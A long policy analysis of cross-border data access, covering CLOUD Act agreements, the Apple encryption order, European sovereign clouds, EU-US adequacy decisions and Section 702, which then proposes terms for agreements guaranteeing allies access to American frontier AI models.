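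Before an agreement takes effect, the attorney general, with the secretary of state's consent, must certify four things to Congress. The partner's law must protect privacy and civil liberties. The partner must limit what it collects and keeps about Americans. The agreement must neither require companies to be able to decrypt data nor prevent them from decrypting it. It must also restrict the partner's orders, including by banning them from targeting American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, or anyone inside the United States.

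Congress then has 180 days to object. The agreement can go ahead unless both houses pass a joint resolution against it, which the president can veto. The first agreement, with Britain, reached the Senate on 4 December 2019, but a clerical error delayed the House's copy until 10 January 2020, according to the IELR Blog. The 180 days therefore ended in July 2020. The agreement took effect on 3 October 2022, exactly three years after the two governments signed it.

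The attorney general must review the certification every five years and explain any renewal to Congress. A revised agreement goes back to Congress for a shorter review period. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises American statutes, points out that no court can review the certification.

### What Britain and the United States promised

The *Cloud Act Agreement between the Governments of the U.S., United Kingdom*, published by the US Department of Justice, commits each government to ensuring that its own law lets companies comply with the other's orders. The agreement does not itself oblige companies to comply, so a British order has only the legal force that British law gives it. The order must concern a crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years and name a specific person, account or device.

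The agreement does not protect the two countries' citizens equally. Britain may not use it to target an American citizen, even one living in London, but the United States may use it to target a British citizen living in Spain. This is because, on the British side, the agreement protects people and organisations located in Britain.

A company that thinks an order breaks these rules can object to the government that issued it. If that fails, it can go to the other government, which can declare that the agreement doesn't cover the order. Each government also named a use of the data that it might refuse to allow. American prosecutors need British permission to use the data in a death-penalty case, and British prosecutors need American permission where a case raises concerns about free speech. Naming these uses in advance leaves less room for argument than a general exception for essential security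 interests.

Otherwise, the two governments kept a lot of freedom. The agreement doesn't affect their other legal powers to obtain data. They may not take a dispute to any court or tribunal. If they can't settle one, either can declare that the agreement no longer applies to a category of orders, and this takes effect as soon as the other receives the notice. Either can also end the agreement on one month's notice, and it will expire in October 2027 unless both agree to extend it.

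### Britain's order to Apple

In January 2025 the British Home Office secretly served Apple with a technical capability notice, an order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that makes a company build or keep a means of access to data. The Home Office wanted access to backups worldwide that were protected by Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud setting that encrypts a customer's backups so that Apple can't read them. Computer Weekly reported that a later tribunal document suggested the order covered all iCloud data, not just data protected by that setting. The document rested on "assumed facts", which the tribunal accepts for the sake of argument because the government won't confirm them.

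The Washington Post revealed the order on 7 February. FIPR (2025), a British research group on internet policy, noted that British law forbids companies from disclosing such orders, even to the US Congress. Apple stopped offering the setting to new British customers later that month and challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance.

Britain had not clearly broken the agreement. The agreement covers orders to hand over data, whereas this notice demanded the ability to obtain it. Congress had told the negotiators neither to require nor to prohibit decryption. The agreement required Britain to tell Washington about important changes in its law, but the Home Office was using a power that dated from 2016. Lutnick also relied on existing law when he cut off Fable. An access agreement that required notice only of new laws would not have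 required warning of either order.

American politicians put pressure on Britain anyway. On 13 February 2025 Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Representative Andy Biggs, a Republican, urged Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, to reconsider cybersecurity cooperation and intelligence sharing with Britain if it didn't withdraw the order. Gabbard replied that her lawyers were examining what the order meant for the CLOUD Act agreement, which bars Britain from demanding Americans' data. In June members and witnesses at a House subcommittee hearing on the agreement discussed ending or renegotiating it.

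This was a serious threat because Britain uses the agreement far more than the United States does. The Justice Department told Congress in late 2024 that Britain had sent American companies more than 20,000 requests in about two years, while the United States had sent British companies 63. Ending the agreement would have returned British police to the slow procedure. It would also have made access to Apple's backups less useful, because American law would again have limited Apple's ability to hand over their contents.

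On 18 August Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a way into Americans' encrypted data. The Home Office then issued a second notice, reportedly limited to British users. EFF (2025), an American digital rights group, objected that limiting the notice to British users didn't make it any better. After the second notice, Apple said that British customers would still not have Advanced Data Protection, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*. In October the tribunal dismissed Apple's case against the first notice.

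Apple filed a new complaint in July 2026. According to CyberInsider, it became public in August, when the tribunal notified Privacy International, a campaign group with its own related case. Malwarebytes' *Apple battles it out again with the UK over encrypted iCloud access* (2026) described the UK's demand as new, but CyberInsider dates the notice to the second half of 2025, so both reports probably describe the same demand. The tribunal had not ruled on the complaint when the reports appeared.

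American pressure therefore seems to have removed Americans from the order and left British users subject to it. The agreement gave Washington grounds to ask for roughly that. But President Trump and Vice President Vance had also raised the matter with British ministers, and Apple was suing, so it is hard to say how much the threat to the agreement contributed.

In this dispute the United States was again the supplier, since its companies held the data that British police wanted. It had a legitimate interest in protecting Americans, and its threat was believable because it could leave the agreement on one month's notice. If an agreement on access to models allowed an equally quick exit, the United States would have the same leverage over the recipient's policies, including those unrelated to AI.

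### Microsoft's promises to Europe

The CLOUD Act agreements don't require any company to keep serving foreign customers. European governments were worried enough about this that on 30 April 2025 Microsoft publicly promised to contest "promptly and vigorously", in court if necessary, any government's order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. It said it would put this promise into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. It also said it would store copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if it had to suspend service.

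Customers could still lose service before a court ruled. Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, pointed out that the promise protects customers only as long as the US government obeys its courts.

The back-up plan also has a gap. Microsoft's announcement says the European partners would take over if a court required it to suspend services. Brad Smith, the company's president, told reporters that the arrangements would begin "if we ever find ourselves losing", according to Fortune. But Lutnick's letter in June 2026 took effect before any court was involved. An agreement could close this gap by letting the partners use the code as soon as service stops.

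Microsoft has sued the government before and cites this as evidence that it will do so again. The Dublin case shows the limits of such suits, because Microsoft won in the appeals court and Congress then changed the law. Microsoft says the new law, the CLOUD Act, guarantees its right to object to American demands that conflict with EU law. But the Act's special procedure for such objections covers only conflicts with the law of a country that has an agreement under the Act. When Microsoft made its announcement, only Britain and Australia had one. For a conflict with EU law, Microsoft would have to rely on the older principle of comity, under which an American judge weighs the foreign country's interests.

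Microsoft also says it invests tens of billions of dollars a year in European data centres, which it cannot move. These work a little like collateral for its promises, since European governments could seize them or let someone else run them. But they would do little to deter Washington from ordering a suspension, because the officials who gave the order would not bear the loss.

### What the companies said under oath

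Six weeks after Microsoft's announcement, Anton Carniaux, its director of legal and public affairs in France, appeared before a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. The senators asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to foreign authorities without France's consent. "No, I cannot guarantee it," he answered, according to the Sénat's *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route*. He added that no such transfer had ever happened. heise online's *Not sovereign* reports that he said Microsoft can refuse an American request only if the request is formally unfounded, and must ask American authorities for permission before telling the customer.

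Carniaux's answer made headlines, but it was simply an accurate description of the CLOUD Act. It was consistent with Microsoft's April promise to contest orders, since a company can contest an order, lose, and then have to obey it.

The French National Assembly held its own hearing on 13 May 2026, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026). Cyrielle Chatelain, who led the inquiry, repeatedly asked Microsoft, Google and Amazon whether they had to hand over French data once an American judge had upheld a request. Google's representative said the company cooperates with judges in every country where it operates. Amazon's representative called the question hypothetical. Corine de Bilbao, the head of Microsoft France, offered to answer in writing. She said Microsoft had handed over no data from European public bodies, but had handed over data in one case involving a private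 company in the past three years. Chatelain concluded from the lack of a plain answer that the companies did have to comply.

The companies had a better answer in their technical safeguards. A customer can encrypt its files and keep the only key, so the provider can't hand over anything readable. This works well for stored files but is harder with a hosted AI model, which has to process a customer's question in readable form. Microsoft and others do sell "confidential computing", which shields data from the operator even while a processor is using it. But none of this protects a customer from being cut off, because the provider can still stop running the machines.

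### The prosecutor's email

On 6 February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. Such sanctions generally bar American companies from providing services to the person named. In May the Associated Press, citing ICC staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, denied that Microsoft had stopped serving the court, according to JusticeInfo.

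Both versions could be true. Microsoft says that it and the court kept in touch during the events that ended in Khan's "disconnection", and it never claimed that he had kept his account. The company later asked a British parliamentary committee to correct its evidence, while maintaining that the ICC had decided who had access, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. The published reports don't establish who made the decision. Either way, Khan lost his account after American sanctions, while the ICC remained a customer.

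The French hearing produced clearer evidence. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the same court, is also under American sanctions. The inquiry's chair, Philippe Latombe, asked Google's representative whether the sanctions prevented Guillou from opening a Gmail account even as a private person, and the representative confirmed that they did.

Microsoft's April promise would probably not have helped either man, since it covers orders to suspend cloud operations in Europe, not sanctions on one person. It also doesn't limit Microsoft's own choices. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith announced that the company had disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after reviewing allegations in The Guardian. He said that Microsoft, like every company, decides what to offer its customers. No state had ordered the decision, which matters to any government that depends on a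 provider, even if many people would approve of what Microsoft did.

### Clouds under European control

The companies also offer "sovereign" clouds, designed to reduce American control over the service. These differ mainly in who runs them:

| Service | Who runs it | Protection against a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Bleu, France | Orange and Capgemini, using Microsoft's technology | Physically separate from Microsoft's public cloud |
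| Delos, Germany | A subsidiary of SAP, using Microsoft's technology | Continuity arrangements with Microsoft |
| S3NS, France | Thales, using Google's technology | Thales has the code and promises 12 months' service if updates stop |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon's European subsidiaries | A copy of the source code in Europe and 12 months' notice before ending a service |

S3NS has gone furthest in limiting American control. Google owns 5% of the company and has a non-voting observer on its board. Google places updates in a quarantine area, and Thales decides whether to install them. In December 2025 S3NS obtained SecNumCloud, a French security certificate. The French government told the Assemblée nationale that certified services must not be subject to the extraterritorial laws of non-EU countries.

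Amazon kept ownership of its European cloud, which opened in January 2026, but it employs European staff and says the service could run even if Europe lost contact with the rest of the world. Latombe was not satisfied and asked Amazon to explain in writing what it would do if the US government ordered it to stop, and whether its contracts provided for nationalising the buildings.

The Senate inquiry objected to Bleu for a different reason. It said French owners might protect the data from American orders, but France would still depend on technology that the American supplier could withhold. Philippe Limantour, Microsoft France's technology director, told the Assembly that systems don't stop overnight without updates, and that it would take a few six-month periods for the risk to become too great. Chatelain cited an estimate from France's cybersecurity agency that attackers take five days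 on average to find and exploit a flaw in a system that has missed an update. Other experts had told her it takes 24 hours.

These estimates may describe different things. A cloud can keep running for a year without updates, but its owners might consider it too risky to keep sensitive data on it for that long. Thales's promise of 12 months is still valuable because it gives customers time to move.

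### Which promises would have helped in June 2026?

A promise by Anthropic to sue might have helped a little. Anthropic knew much more about the model than its customer Legion and could have gone to court the morning after the cut-off, whereas Legion took 11 days to sue. Anthropic would still have faced the rule that exempts export controls from ordinary judicial review. A lawsuit might also have annoyed the officials it was negotiating with, although Anthropic was already in court against the Pentagon over being blacklisted and still reached a settlement with Lutnick.

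Microsoft's Swiss code store would not have restored access to Fable, because Microsoft promised to store its own code there and Fable's weights belong to Anthropic. Microsoft's promise to contest orders probably wouldn't have applied either, since Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence and did not order Microsoft to suspend its cloud services.

Amazon's 12 months' notice would have been ideal in theory, but no contract could have required a provider to defy the order. European staff are one of the main attractions of a sovereign cloud, but they would have made no difference because the order covered access by any foreigner anywhere.

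A disconnected installation would have been much harder to switch off. Google told the Assembly that it already sells systems that include AI and run without any connection to Google's network, and that they are popular in defence and finance. A model running on such a system would have kept working on the night of 12 June. But installing Fable on a customer's machines would have meant handing over a copy of its weights, which is much more clearly an export than hosted access is.

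The most useful protection was the ability to switch to another model, which required no promise about government orders. De Bilbao said that Microsoft's cloud offers more than 11,000 models, including some from OpenAI and France's Mistral. A customer that had already tested its software with one of those models could have switched to it the evening Fable disappeared, as long as Microsoft's cloud itself stayed available.

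## Data adequacy decisions and American surveillance law

A European company that stores its customers' records on an American cloud is exporting personal data, and EU law restricts such exports. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can lift most of the restrictions by issuing an adequacy decision, a finding that a foreign country protects personal data well enough for companies to send it there freely. The country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own, as Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* explains.

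American companies want an adequacy decision because it lets them serve 450 million Europeans without separate legal paperwork for each transfer. To get it, the US government has had to accept limits on what its intelligence agencies may do with Europeans' data. Europe supplies the data and the market and can cut off the United States, which reverses the usual roles. The reversal is incomplete because European companies also depend on American services and would suffer if the data stopped flowing.

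Europe got American security agencies to accept new limits on their own work, at least on paper, after its highest court twice struck down the arrangement for transatlantic data transfers. No foreign partner obtained such limits in the arms, fuel or cloud cases.

### Safe Harbour and the Snowden documents

The first arrangement, Safe Harbour, dates from 2000. American companies publicly promised to follow a set of privacy principles, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could punish those that broke their promises. National security requirements overrode the principles, and the intelligence agencies made no commitments of their own.

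In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, gave journalists documents showing how the agency obtained foreigners' messages from companies such as Facebook, Google and Microsoft. The agency relied on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Under that section, a special court approves the government's general procedures once a year. Analysts then choose individual foreigners abroad as targets, without a warrant for each, and American companies must hand over the targets' communications. Section 702 is used to gather foreign intelligence, whereas CLOUD Act orders are used to gather evidence of a crime.

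In June 2013, Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish data protection regulator that Facebook, which had its European headquarters in Dublin, was sending his data to the United States. The regulator refused to investigate because the Commission had already approved Safe Harbour. Schrems went to court, and an Irish judge referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union. On 6 October 2015 that court declared the Commission's decision invalid. It held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of people's messages violates the essence of the right to privacy, and that a system giving people no legal remedy violates their right to judicial protection.

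President Obama had already made a concession in January 2014, when his Presidential Policy Directive 28 told agencies to make their interception of communications "as tailored as feasible". The directive restricted the use of data collected in bulk to six purposes, such as countering terrorism, and extended some of the limits on keeping and sharing Americans' data to foreigners' data. It came before the court ruled, which suggests that Snowden's disclosures and the anger of allied governments prompted it.

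### Privacy Shield

The replacement, Privacy Shield, took effect in July 2016. Congress had helped that February by passing the Judicial Redress Act, which let Europeans sue US agencies over some mishandling of their records but did little for people under intelligence surveillance. The State Department appointed an Ombudsperson to take Europeans' complaints about surveillance, and intelligence officials described their limits on collection in letters to the Commission.

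Schrems had meanwhile revised his complaint, and it reached the Court of Justice again. On 16 July 2020 the court annulled Privacy Shield too. It found that Section 702 did not confine surveillance of foreigners to what was strictly necessary, and that Obama's directive gave them no rights they could enforce in court. The Ombudsperson reported to the secretary of state and had no evident power to give intelligence agencies binding orders. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) summarises both rulings as finding fault with American privacy limits and the lack of redress.

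### An executive order instead of a statute

President Biden's Executive Order 14086, signed in October 2022, addressed the second ruling almost point by point. Agencies may intercept communications only when necessary for an approved intelligence priority and proportionate to it, and they must consider the privacy of people of every nationality. The order lists 12 permitted objectives and forbids interception meant to suppress dissent or to give American companies a commercial advantage. Agencies may still collect data in bulk if they can't get what they need through targeted collection.

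The order also created a process for Europeans to complain about American surveillance. They file a complaint with their national data protection authority, which passes it to an officer in the US intelligence director's office. The complainant or an intelligence agency can appeal the officer's decision to a panel of three judges on the new Data Protection Review Court. The judges come from outside the government, a special advocate argues the complainant's side, and the agencies must obey the panel's decision. Every complainant gets the same reply, that the review either found no violation or ordered a remedy, so they never learn whether anyone spied on them.

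The attorney general decides which countries' citizens can use this procedure, and may choose only countries that allow personal data to flow to the United States for commercial purposes. If the EU stopped these transfers, the United States could withdraw EU citizens' right to complain. The Commission adopted its third adequacy decision, for what is now called the Data Privacy Framework, on 10 July 2023 (Bossi Malafosse, *Appeal seeking annulment of the data privacy framework dismissed*).

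| Change on the American side | Legal form | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' privacy promises, 2000 | Commerce Department principles, enforced by the FTC | The Commerce Department |
| Limits on using and keeping foreigners' data, 2014 | Presidential directive | The president |
| Right to sue over some records, 2016 | Act of Congress | Congress, or the attorney general for a particular country |
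| Ombudsperson, 2016 | State Department appointment and official letters | The secretary of state or the president |
| Proportionality rule and review court, 2022 | Executive order and a regulation by the attorney general | The president, or the attorney general for the regulation |

The one statute in the table barely addresses surveillance, and Congress has never written comparable protection for foreigners into Section 702. Schrems's campaign group, noyb, argues in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) that Biden used an executive order because the United States could not pass legislation. It also argues that the review court is really part of the Justice Department, and that President Trump could change the order at any time.

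A president could abolish the review court, but officials must follow the rules that established it until someone changes them. The US Supreme Court held in 1974 that an attorney general's regulation protecting the Watergate prosecutor bound the government while it remained in force. A president would normally have to abolish the review court openly, and Europe could respond. The list of permitted surveillance objectives is easier to change, because the executive order lets the president add to it in secret if publication would endanger national security.

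Trump revoked dozens of Biden's orders on his first day back in office, but this one was still in force 17 months later, in late June 2026. The most likely reason is that American companies would lose their easy access to European data without it.

### The watchdog loses its members

Biden's order relied partly on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-seat watchdog that Congress created after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In it, Biden asked the board to check the agencies' new procedures and review the complaints system every year.

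On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump took office, a White House official emailed Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, two Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, asking them to resign within two days. They did not, and Trump fired them, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). He also fired a third member, Sharon Bradford Franklin, and accused none of the three of wrongdoing. This left the board with one member, too few for a quorum.

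LeBlanc and Felten sued and won in May. Judge Reggie Walton reasoned that if the president could fire members at will, the board would be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", as quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. On 1 July an appeals court, the D.C. Circuit (2025), suspended Walton's order. It noted that the law creating the board does not expressly restrict the president's power to remove members, and it declined to infer a restriction because the board analyses and advises but does not decide cases. The court later paused the appeal until the Supreme Court decided a case about an FTC commissioner, according to Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues (2025), in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*.

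The FTC's statute explicitly allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", but on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a removal without cause in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The ruling gives presidents unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. Clearer drafting by Congress therefore probably would not have saved the oversight board either. The board members' case seems to have been still undecided on 13 November, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, asked the judges to rule for them.

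### Latombe's challenge

Philippe Latombe, the French MP who later chaired the parliamentary hearing on American cloud companies, asked the EU's General Court to annul the 2023 decision. He argued that the review court was not independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, rejected both arguments on 3 September 2025. It noted that the attorney general could dismiss the review court's judges only for cause, and held that their review of bulk collection after it took place was a sufficient check.

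The General Court assessed American law as it stood in July 2023, so it did not consider the firings of January 2025. It said the Commission had to keep monitoring American law and could suspend, amend or repeal its adequacy decision if that law changed.

Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. The official notice, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (EUR-Lex, 2025), lists the United States and Ireland as parties alongside the Commission. The Court of Justice has also allowed Microsoft to join on the Commission's side, according to *Microsoft поможет Еврокомиссии отстоять механизм передачи данных из ЕС в США* (ServerNews, 2026). The court had not ruled by 19 November 2026, when *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reported on the case.

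Latombe's appeal might never reach the question of surveillance. EU Law Analysis (2025) points out that because he sued directly rather than through a national court, he has to show that the EU-US Data Privacy Framework directly affects him. The General Court did not decide whether it does, and the Court of Justice could dismiss the appeal by finding that it does not.

Predictions about the merits are also unreliable. In data-transfer cases, the court receives a non-binding opinion from an adviser called the advocate general. It followed that opinion in 2015, but in 2020 it decided a question that a different advocate general had suggested leaving alone. Joe Jones, a specialist quoted by the Cross-Border Data Forum, therefore overstated the pattern when he said the judges had done "a 180" on the advocate general in these cases.

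Schrems is drafting another challenge, based on the *Slaughter* ruling. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, urged the Commission to review the framework because of that ruling. Louisa Klingvall, a Commission official, told a conference in November that an assessment was under way but that the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. The FTC does regulate companies, not intelligence agencies. But the EU's treaties require independent oversight of commercial data use too, and noyb counts 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision. The framework could be struck down for lacking that independent oversight even if its limits on surveillance were satisfactory.

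### Section 702 has expired

The American law at the centre of the dispute lapsed in June 2026, for the first time since Congress passed it, after a failed House vote described by DiMolfetta (2026) in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*. Surveillance continued because the special court's yearly approvals remain valid until they expire, and companies must keep handing over communications until then, as McDaniel (2026) explains in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*. The present approvals run until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

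Supporters hope to renew the law before the new Congress sits in January. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, proposed attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill, and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, warned that next year's version would be "a very different 702" (Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Congress had not renewed the law by 20 November.

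Europe had very little to do with this dispute. Democratic support for renewing the law collapsed in the spring after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyal housing-finance official, to run the intelligence director's office temporarily. The reformers' main demands concern Americans whose messages the agencies collect along with foreigners'. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) calls for a warrant requirement and a ban on buying Americans' information from data brokers. If the law remained lapsed after March, the dispute in Washington would give Europeans more protection than 13 years of European pressure has won them from Congress. Europeans might gain nothing if Congress instead renewed the law with a warrant requirement for Americans.

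### Did the agencies collect less?

Judging by public figures, Europe's data adequacy decisions don't seem to have reduced American surveillance. The US intelligence director's office estimated that Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act had about 89,000 targets in 2013 and about 292,000 in 2024. In April 2024, nine months after the European Commission approved the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, Congress widened the range of companies that the government can compel to help with Section 702 surveillance, and the Commission left its decision in place.

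Those figures are inconclusive. Agencies might have found more people worth watching, and targeting each of the 292,000 could be proportionate under Biden's order. They could also have stopped other kinds of interception that they never publicly counted. Europeans can't tell, because the review court's decisions are secret, and the oversight board that could have examined the agencies' files and published its findings lost its quorum in January 2025.

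Before 2022, a German who suspected American surveillance had no independent body to complain to. Such a person can now take the complaint to judges from outside the government, whose decisions bind the agencies. The agencies also had to rewrite their internal rules to fit the executive order, and their lawyers presumably take written rules seriously. But nobody outside the classified system has shown that an agency gave up a collection programme because of European pressure. The evidence supports only the claim that outsiders can change a security agency's written rules and who may question the agency.

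Washington had reasonable grounds for conceding no more than that. McDaniel reported that officials credit Section 702 with contributing to over 60% of the president's daily briefing. American officials have also complained that Europe holds them to a higher standard than its own intelligence agencies. The complaint has some merit, because the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. But in October 2020 the Court of Justice applied similar limits to British, French and Belgian laws that made telecoms companies keep or hand over data.

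### A court that neither side controls

Washington acted because a court outside either side's control could take away a benefit they both valued. The Commission had negotiated both of the annulled deals and defended them before the judges. Without the court's intervention, it would probably have kept them going while asking for improvements. Its mild response to the firings and to *Slaughter* also suggests this.

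Schrems could start a case without the Commission's permission, and the judges had no deal of their own to protect. In Williamson's account of pledged assets, a pledge is useless if its holder would never dare to seize it. The court partly solved this problem by taking the decision to seize away from the Commission, which had the most to lose from a dispute.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has no power over the National Security Agency. It can only invalidate the European Commission's adequacy decision, and the White House then chooses what to offer to have it restored. Each American offer has therefore followed the wording of the previous judgment, and the court's rulings constrain the officials who draft surveillance rules more than those who intercept messages.

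Commercial losses did influence security policy here, though they fell on companies and not on the agencies. Losses from an AI cut-off would fall the same way. But companies have years to lobby after an adequacy decision is lost, because the loss lasts until the two governments agree on a new one. In June 2026 Lutnick acted within a day of Amazon's call.

### Years of uncertainty

More than nine years passed between Snowden's disclosures and Biden's order. Schrems needed over two years to get Safe Harbour struck down, and Privacy Shield then lasted four years before the court annulled it. The surveillance continued throughout. Developers could release many generations of AI models in nine years.

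Companies bore most of the burden of enforcement. They had no adequacy decision for nine months after the first ruling and for almost three years after the second, about a third of the time between October 2015 and December 2026. The second ruling, in 2020, gave them no grace period. Most relied instead on standard contractual clauses, model terms in which the American recipient promises to protect the data, but they had to assess for themselves whether American law would let the recipient keep that promise.

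In early 2022, Austrian and French regulators found that websites using Google's visitor-counting software were sending data to America illegally. In May 2023, the Irish regulator fined Meta, Facebook's owner, 1.2 billion euros for transfers it had made under standard clauses since the ruling. The Commission's new decision made such transfers lawful again two months later.

More than 3,700 organisations were participating in the framework in November 2026. The law firm Skadden (2025) advises companies to keep mapping where their American data goes and to have standard clauses ready in case the court annuls the framework too. The clauses are only a partial safeguard because the assessments behind them now also rely on Biden's order. If the court found the order's limits on surveillance too weak, or if Trump revoked it, companies would have to reassess the framework and the clauses at the same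 time.

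## Treaty terms, penalties and mutual dependence in a frontier access agreement

On access to frontier models, the United States has given its partners only declarations of intent and a sales programme. Transfers of personal data to the United States at least rest on a published decision that judges can strike down.

### What Washington's partners have signed

ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists seven first signatories of Pax Silica, the American-led effort to secure AI supply chains: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, they name frontier models among the technologies on which they want to cooperate. In the one sentence on access, they say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. They did not define a trusted partner or agree on a notice period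 or a way to settle disputes.

Britain and Japan therefore already had this assurance when Lutnick cut off their citizens on 12 June. He did not clearly break it, because a government can keep a promise to endeavour even if its efforts fail. The EU joined when the cut-off was already public. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) is dated 25 June, 13 days after Fable went offline.

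The American AI Exports Program offers buyers even less. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin research institute GPPi, reports that the Commerce Department invited groups of companies to propose complete packages, from chips to applications, and received 78 proposals. The chosen groups can get financing, preferential export licensing and official help in winning contracts, but GPPi describes no guarantee that a package will keep working for the buyer. The most useful term for a buyer may be an exception to the rule that the models must come from American-owned companies. It sometimes allows a "national champion" such as Mistral to supply the model in its home country, and an order against Fable wouldn't affect that model.

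Washington has a commercial reason to offer more. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026) urges the US government to win over treaty allies and undecided countries before China can offer a credible alternative. Those countries will be harder to win over if they fear being cut off.

On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration, a follow-up to Pax Silica. (Some reports, including EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), give the number as nine.) Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to protect sensitive technologies, including software and know-how, from theft and illicit transfer, and said that mutually beneficial access to new technology is important. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and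 nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), the declaration creates no treaty-like obligations. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the signatories did not specify how they will carry it out. The governments have thus begun to set out what a recipient is expected to do, which is to stop technology leaking, but not what the supplier is expected to do in return.

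Washington may also want exclusivity. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) discusses a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, to the 35 signatories of a separate American statement on AI. Under the draft, signing the Pax Silica Declaration is a commitment that countries cannot combine with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation that Kazakhstan had joined as well as signing Pax Silica. But the draft does not mention China, and Brookings worries that the wording could also cover joint projects among allies. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send the letter.

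Given what exclusivity cost India at Tarapur, an access agreement should state that the recipient may buy models from others and build its own.

### An exemption written into law

The strongest version of the agreement would start with an act of Congress. The act would bar the Commerce Department from requiring a licence for hosted access by certified organisations in named countries, unless it followed the agreement's suspension procedure. Congress has already provided for something similar in arms exports. Since September 2024, approved users in Australia and Britain have been able to receive many American defence goods without a licence, although some technologies are still excluded.

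If such a law had been in force on 12 June, Lutnick could not have used his letter to cut off a certified British bank. But Anthropic would have had to distinguish the bank's staff from other users. It could probably have done this for the few organisations using Mythos but not for the public using Fable, so the exemption would have protected institutions but not individual subscribers.

The law should also entitle certified users to the same version of a model, at the same time, as comparable American customers. This would have helped on 26 June, when Lutnick restored access to Mythos for American institutions only.

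A determined government could get round the exemption by asking a company to withhold a model, as the White House did with GPT-5.6. It could also use sanctions powers instead of export law, or move a class of models onto an excluded list. Congress could close some of these gaps by treating any official request that a company obeys as a suspension, and by naming the other statutes that the exemption overrides. But it could not stop a later Congress from repealing the exemption.

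Even a long-standing exemption can also be narrowed. Canada had been broadly exempt from American arms licensing for decades when the State Department sharply narrowed the exemption in April 1999, because people had used it to divert goods to other countries. Washington restored much of it in 2001, after Canada agreed to screen the companies and people handling the goods.

### Grounds and notice

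The agreement would list the dangers that justify suspension. A supplier would be very unlikely to accept a list that omitted serious bypasses of a model's safeguards or leaks of access through the recipient's territory. The recipient should insist on excluding trade disputes and disputes between the supplier government and its own developers, such as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The response to a listed danger should also be the narrowest that works. Officials would first have the provider block the dangerous kind of request, then suspend particular users, and withdraw the whole model only if neither step was enough.

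For the bypass, the parties could borrow the severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with other companies. Amazon's discovery would have scored low if Anthropic's comparison in June was right, and high if Fox Business's sources were right that testers had unlocked Mythos's abilities. Both sides would still have argued, but about the same question. The suspected Chinese access to Mythos would have justified closing that group's way in, but nothing more.

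No list prevents an official from overstating a danger on a Friday afternoon. It only gives someone else a standard to apply afterwards.

The agreement could require the supplier to give 72 hours' notice before withdrawing access, except in emergencies. If that period had started with Lutnick's letter on Friday 12 June, it would have run until late on Monday night in Evian, where the G7 summit had just opened. Allied leaders could have raised the matter while their citizens still had the model, and companies would have had a weekend to test a replacement.

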